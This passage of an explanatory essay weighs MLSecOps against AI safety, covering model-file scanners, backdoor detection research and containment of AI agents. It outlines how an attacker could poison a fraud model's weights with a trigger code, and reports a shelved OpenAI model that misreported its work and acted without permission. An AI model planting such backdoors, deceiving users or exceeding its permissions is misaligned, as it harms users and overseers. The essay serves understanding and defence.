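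DITTO works out what the instructions would do, then uses a language model to assess whether that looks malicious. It did best, but its makers also assembled the test, and the result depends on the language model. With GPT-4.1-nano, a small OpenAI model, it missed 24 of the 92 malicious files. DITTO's makers did not test Guardian, so ModelScan's error rates can't be used to correct Protect AI's 2025 figures.

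### Why most alarms would be false

ModelScan raised 113 alarms in this test, and 76 of them (67%) were correct. The rate was that high only because nearly 9% of the test files were malicious. Malicious files are probably far rarer on a public site, so a smaller share of alarms would be correct there.

Suppose, for illustration, that 1 in 1,000 pickle files is malicious. Among 100,000 files, 100 would then be malicious. If ModelScan could read them all and made errors at the same rates as in the test, it would catch about 92 of the malicious files and also flag 4.9% of the harmless ones, or about 4,900 files. Fewer than 2 in every 100 alarms would be real. If 1 file in 100 were malicious, about 16 in every 100 alarms would be real.

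The 4.9% is uncertain because the harmless files were not a random sample. Of the 959, 685 were files for which Hugging Face had no valid scan result. Another 21 were the harmless files that the site had marked as unsafe. ModelScan flagged all 21, which account for more than half of its 37 false alarms. Without them, its false alarm rate would be about 2.2%, and about 4 in every 100 alarms in the example would be real. The rate on ordinary files is unknown, but most alarms would be false at any plausible rate.

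How much false alarms matter depends on who is scanning. Hugging Face would have to clear thousands of harmless models or leave them wrongly labelled. A bank that downloads ten pickle files a year would get a false alarm about every other year, and could easily have someone check it. The bank might also reject any file that can run unexpected code, whatever the code's purpose. Many of the "false" alarms would be correct under that rule, which is close to Guardian's.

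### Has the "SolarWinds moment" come?

In an attack discovered in 2020, hackers put malicious code into an update of SolarWinds' network management software, which thousands of customers, including US government agencies, had installed. After the December 2023 hearing, Swanson wrote in a post for Protect AI that AI's reliance on common open source parts "sets the stage for a major security vulnerability, akin to the 'SolarWinds incident'".

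Both ShadowRay campaigns differed from the SolarWinds attack because nobody tampered with Ray itself, and the attackers had to find each exposed cluster themselves. The first campaign could have led to an attack more like SolarWinds. Some of the tokens that Oligo found would have let an attacker replace a company's models on Hugging Face, and anyone who trusted the company might then have downloaded the altered versions. Oligo did not report that this happened.

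Malicious models on Hugging Face are closer to the SolarWinds attack in method, since the victim downloads the malicious code. Digregorio and colleagues cite earlier research that found 91 such models in three months, and Hawkins and Thompson mention an attack involving more than 100. But an upload from an unknown account is much less dangerous than a poisoned update from a trusted supplier, and neither team reports nearly as many victims as SolarWinds had.

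Swanson's wording allows a looser reading, because he wrote of a "vulnerability" and SolarWinds was a break-in at a supplier. The flaw in Log4j, the logging library he had mentioned to Snyk, fits his description better. Ray is fairly similar to Log4j, since it is a common open source component with a serious weakness that criminals were still exploiting two years after it became public. The main difference is that Log4j was built into other products, so many companies did not know they had it, while Ray's victims were running Ray themselves and had left it open to the internet.

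## Is MLSecOps a form of AI safety?

MLSecOps is mostly AI security, the protection of AI systems against attackers. AI safety means preventing harm from AI systems, including harm that involves no attacker. The two overlap because an attacker can make a safe model dangerous, and because Protect AI's fourth pillar, trusted AI, covers subjects researchers usually class as safety. But MLSecOps is little help against a model that misbehaves because of how its developers trained it.

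### What Protect AI meant by "safer"

In his Forbes article, Swanson wrote that building "a safer AI-powered world" starts with complete visibility and auditability, so that companies can secure their AI against threats. He told Congress that a secure model was "the cornerstone for a safe AI application." In both passages, he treats safety as roughly what a company gets once its models are secure.

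The trusted AI pillar goes further. As described in the Forbes article, it calls for models that decide fairly regardless of race, gender or age, avoid ethical conflicts, and do not operate as black boxes. Swanson was less sure in the interview with Snyk, where he called the pillar "a little bit ambiguous" and hard to work out, partly because it can depend on how a model treats one individual. He said that legal and machine learning teams handled this work. Podjarny replied that companies such as TikTok and Meta had eventually merged it with security, and Swanson agreed with him that thinking about unintended consequences is already a habit in security.

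Podjarny then suggested that people looking for tools should search for "explainability or safety", and Swanson agreed. This is a narrow sense of safety. It covers a loan model that discriminates but doesn't obviously cover an AI agent that lies about what it has done.

### Does a list of ingredients explain a decision?

An MLBOM would not show the bank why its fraud model blocked one customer's payment, despite Swanson's claim in Forbes. An explanation tool is more likely to, because it works on the finished model. It might change the amount, country or hour of the payment and check which change reverses the decision, which requires no information about the training data.

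Swanson seems to have known this. He told Snyk about separate products for the job: Skater, an open source project from one of his earlier companies, and tools from H2O and Fiddler. He also said that explaining a model is "a little bit more attainable" for a company that built it and knows its supply chain. This claim is easier to defend than the one in Forbes.

Large language models make the Forbes version even harder to believe. In *Models as Insider Risks in the Super Intelligence Era* (2026), Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, wrote that nobody can attribute a model's outputs to specific training data or weight settings. If he is right, even a perfect record of the data would leave most outputs unexplained.

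### Where researchers draw the line

*AI Safety vs. AI Security* (Lin, Sun and Shroff, 2025) distinguishes safety, which deals with unintended harm, from security, which deals with deliberate attack. In its example, Alice sends Bob a message over a noisy line. She can add a checksum, a number computed from the message, so that Bob will notice if noise has corrupted anything. But an attacker could change the message in the same way the noise did and compute a new checksum to match. To stop the attacker, Alice needs a code that depends on a secret key.

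Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, distinguishes safety, which prevents a system from harming the world around it, from security, which protects the system against outside threats.

These definitions usually agree, but they can classify misuse differently. If a criminal tricks a chatbot into writing malicious code, Lin and colleagues call it a security problem because someone attacked the chatbot's filters. Under Khlaaf's definition, the harm the code does to other people would be a safety problem. Lin and colleagues note that the International AI Safety Report, a government-backed review of the science, also counts malicious use under safety. Someone who defines safety that broadly could fairly call much of MLSecOps safety work.

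Khlaaf also objects to equating safety with alignment, which means making an AI system's goals and behaviour match human values. Khlaaf treats alignment as a kind of requirement, a statement of what the system should do, and argues that a system can meet its requirements and still hurt someone. For example, a self-driving car may be required to move into the correct lane for a turn, but a separate safety rule has to stop it from cutting in so sharply that other drivers must brake or swerve.

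Trusted AI falls under safety in most of these schemes. The networking company Cisco (2025) defines AI safety partly as fair and transparent behaviour, and *Security-First AI* (2025) also puts understandable decisions and accountability under safety. The other four pillars are mainly about security, although governance serves both. Swanson's list is therefore a security programme with a safety subject added.

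Managing safety and security together may still be sensible. Lin and colleagues argue for this because neither can make up for a lack of the other, and because the two can conflict. Making a model more transparent helps its developers debug it but may show attackers its weak points. Training a model to resist attacks can make it less accurate on ordinary inputs. Their plan for joint management includes secure MLOps as just one of several safeguards.

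Protect AI's community distinguished only loosely between security and safety. The MLSecOps Podcast recapped its first season in a two-part episode, *AI/ML Security in Retrospect*. The first part covered adversarial attacks, supply chain flaws and red teaming, in which testers play the attacker. The second covered governance, model provenance and trusted AI. This looks more like a division between attacks and oversight than between security and safety, since provenance is also what lets a bank trace a tampered model. The hosts may also have just needed two parts of similar length. A later episode on hidden risks in AI supply chains, with Keith Hoodlet of Trail of Bits, also covered bias testing and compliance.

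### When security is safety work

Some of the harm that safety researchers worry about can start with a break-in. In an example from Lin and colleagues, an attacker who poisons a hospital's training data can skew its diagnoses. Someone who steals a language model's weights can retrain the copy to answer requests that the original refuses, and the developer cannot switch the copy off. Someone who can alter the weights in place can do the same to the version everybody uses. Ordinary security measures such as access controls and hashes therefore protect the public as well as the company.

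Backdoors in third-party models are the hardest of these cases. Suppose an attacker wants to plant one in PayBase, the made-up public model on which the bank built its fraud detector:

1. The attacker takes the clean model and prepares extra training examples. Most are normal payments with correct labels, and some are frauds that carry a certain reference code and the label "honest".
2. Training on these examples adjusts the weights until the model handles normal payments as before and passes anything with the code.
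3. The attacker saves the model. The new file has the same layout as the old one and calls the same functions. Only the numbers have changed.

A file scanner won't detect a backdoor in a model's weights, and switching to a weights-only format won't remove it. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) treats malware scanning as a first defence against code hidden in model files, and poisoned weights as a separate problem. Checking the file's hash wouldn't reveal the backdoor either if the publisher's own copy already had it.

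Ordinary testing is also likely to miss it, since the testers don't know the code. Further training may not remove it either. Microsoft cites earlier work by the AI developer Anthropic on "sleeper agents", language models with deliberately planted backdoors, in which several kinds of safety training failed to remove the hidden behaviour.

### Can anyone detect a backdoor?

Researchers can sometimes find a backdoor in a model, but showing that a model has none is much harder. *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) presents a scanner called Neural Sentinel, which looks for unusual differences in the weights, using a clean reference copy if there is one. It also searches for possible triggers and examines the model's internal activity and answers. The wider study covered models of very different designs, with 124 million to 31.3 billion parameters (the numbers that make up a model).

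The scanner's makers ran it on 22 models, of which five had backdoors and 17 were clean. It labelled four of the five "backdoored" and the fifth "suspicious", the same label it gave all 17 clean models.

Every model the scanner labeled backdoored was backdoored, but it did not clear any models. A bank that rejected every model labeled suspicious would have had none left to use, while accepting them would have let in 1 backdoored model among 18. The researchers tested the scanner on the same models they had used to develop it, so it may do worse on others. They recommend using it to decide which models to investigate, but say the results don't support using it to approve clean models in general.

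Other methods score higher on narrower tests. In *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026) report 100% accuracy on LoRA adapters, small add-on files that modify a language model. They trained their detector on clean and poisoned adapters, so it might not recognise a new kind of attack. The method in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) identified part of the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors without running the model, but it was tested on only two small models. When the researchers added a training penalty to eight backdoored models, the trigger no longer ranked first overall, though traces of it remained in the weights.

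Microsoft's scanner relies on a different weakness, which is that backdoored models tend to memorise the examples used to poison them. The scanner gets the model to leak some of that text, then searches it for triggers. Microsoft tested the method on models of up to 14 billion parameters and describes the false alarm rate as low, but its announcement gives no figure. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tests the scanner's premise on a model whose backdoor responds to obsessive talk about Harry Potter. Only 1 of 512 text samples from the model had anything to do with the backdoor. The test covered only one backdoor, and Microsoft had already warned that its scanner works best when the trigger produces one fixed response.

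### GPT-6.1 Astra

In September 2026 OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to add to ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex the following month. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that the company confirmed the decision and gave safety as the reason.

*OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026) reports two problems with the scrapped model that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described to the Wall Street Journal. The model was more deceptive than its predecessor and did not always tell users honestly what it had or hadn't done. It also went ahead with tasks without asking permission, and sometimes turned to outside tools and services even when that might be unsafe.

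Neither account mentions an attacker. The model could have behaved the same way even if OpenAI had kept a complete MLBOM for it, with every dataset recorded, every file free of malicious code and every hash correct. A good record might help engineers work out which change in training had made it worse, but someone would first have to notice the behaviour, which researchers did here by testing the model.

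Swanson told Snyk that companies should run something like unit tests (small automatic checks) on models to see whether they make the expected decisions, which is the closest his version of MLSecOps comes to an alignment test. Such tests would be easier to apply to a fraud model, where the bank knows the right answer for past payments, than to an agent that can mislead the person checking its work. OpenAI also said in its response that it would work on making future models safer, which MLSecOps doesn't provide for.

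### From laptop to employee

In 2023 Swanson told Congress that a model was an asset, like a database or an employee's laptop, and he used the laptop comparison again in Forbes. The comparison covers protecting a model from theft and malware, but it leaves out concerns about how the model itself might behave.

AI agents, which act through other software, make that comparison less useful. By 2026 Palo Alto Networks, which now sells Protect AI's technology, was warning about agents that "go rogue" and about "agentic insiders". In security, an insider is someone, such as an employee, who has legitimate access and can misuse it.

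Nadella took up the same idea in October 2026, when he argued that companies should treat all advanced models as insider risks because any capable actor with access to important systems can make mistakes or be compromised, even if it isn't malicious. He wants companies to assume from the start that a model is compromised, and to keep the controls on its access and actions outside the model, where it cannot change them. Tamper-proof logs should record every meaningful action, and an authorised person should be able to stop the model mid-task. He also wants to see models' written reasoning but does not think anyone can rely on it.

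This is much closer to AI safety than Protect AI's early material was. A limit on what an agent can do works the same way whether a criminal has hijacked the agent or its training went wrong, and the company doesn't have to know which. Lin and colleagues list emergency shutdown as a safety measure and point out that it needs protection against tampering, which is a security job.

But Nadella begins his proposal by "setting aside the hard problem of alignment." He does not discuss how to change what a model tries to do, for instance by training it on people's judgements of its answers, which Lin and colleagues count as a central part of safety. Containment would probably have reduced the harm from GPT-6.1 Astra. Access limits could have blocked some of the unsafe services, and logs could have exposed false reports about its work, but neither would have made the model more honest.

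Containment is also weakest where an agent needs broad powers to be useful. If the bank lets an agent freeze accounts that look fraudulent, the agent can freeze the accounts of honest customers without exceeding its permissions. The bank can log every freeze, cap the number per hour and have a person review them, but it still depends on the agent's judgement for most of the work.
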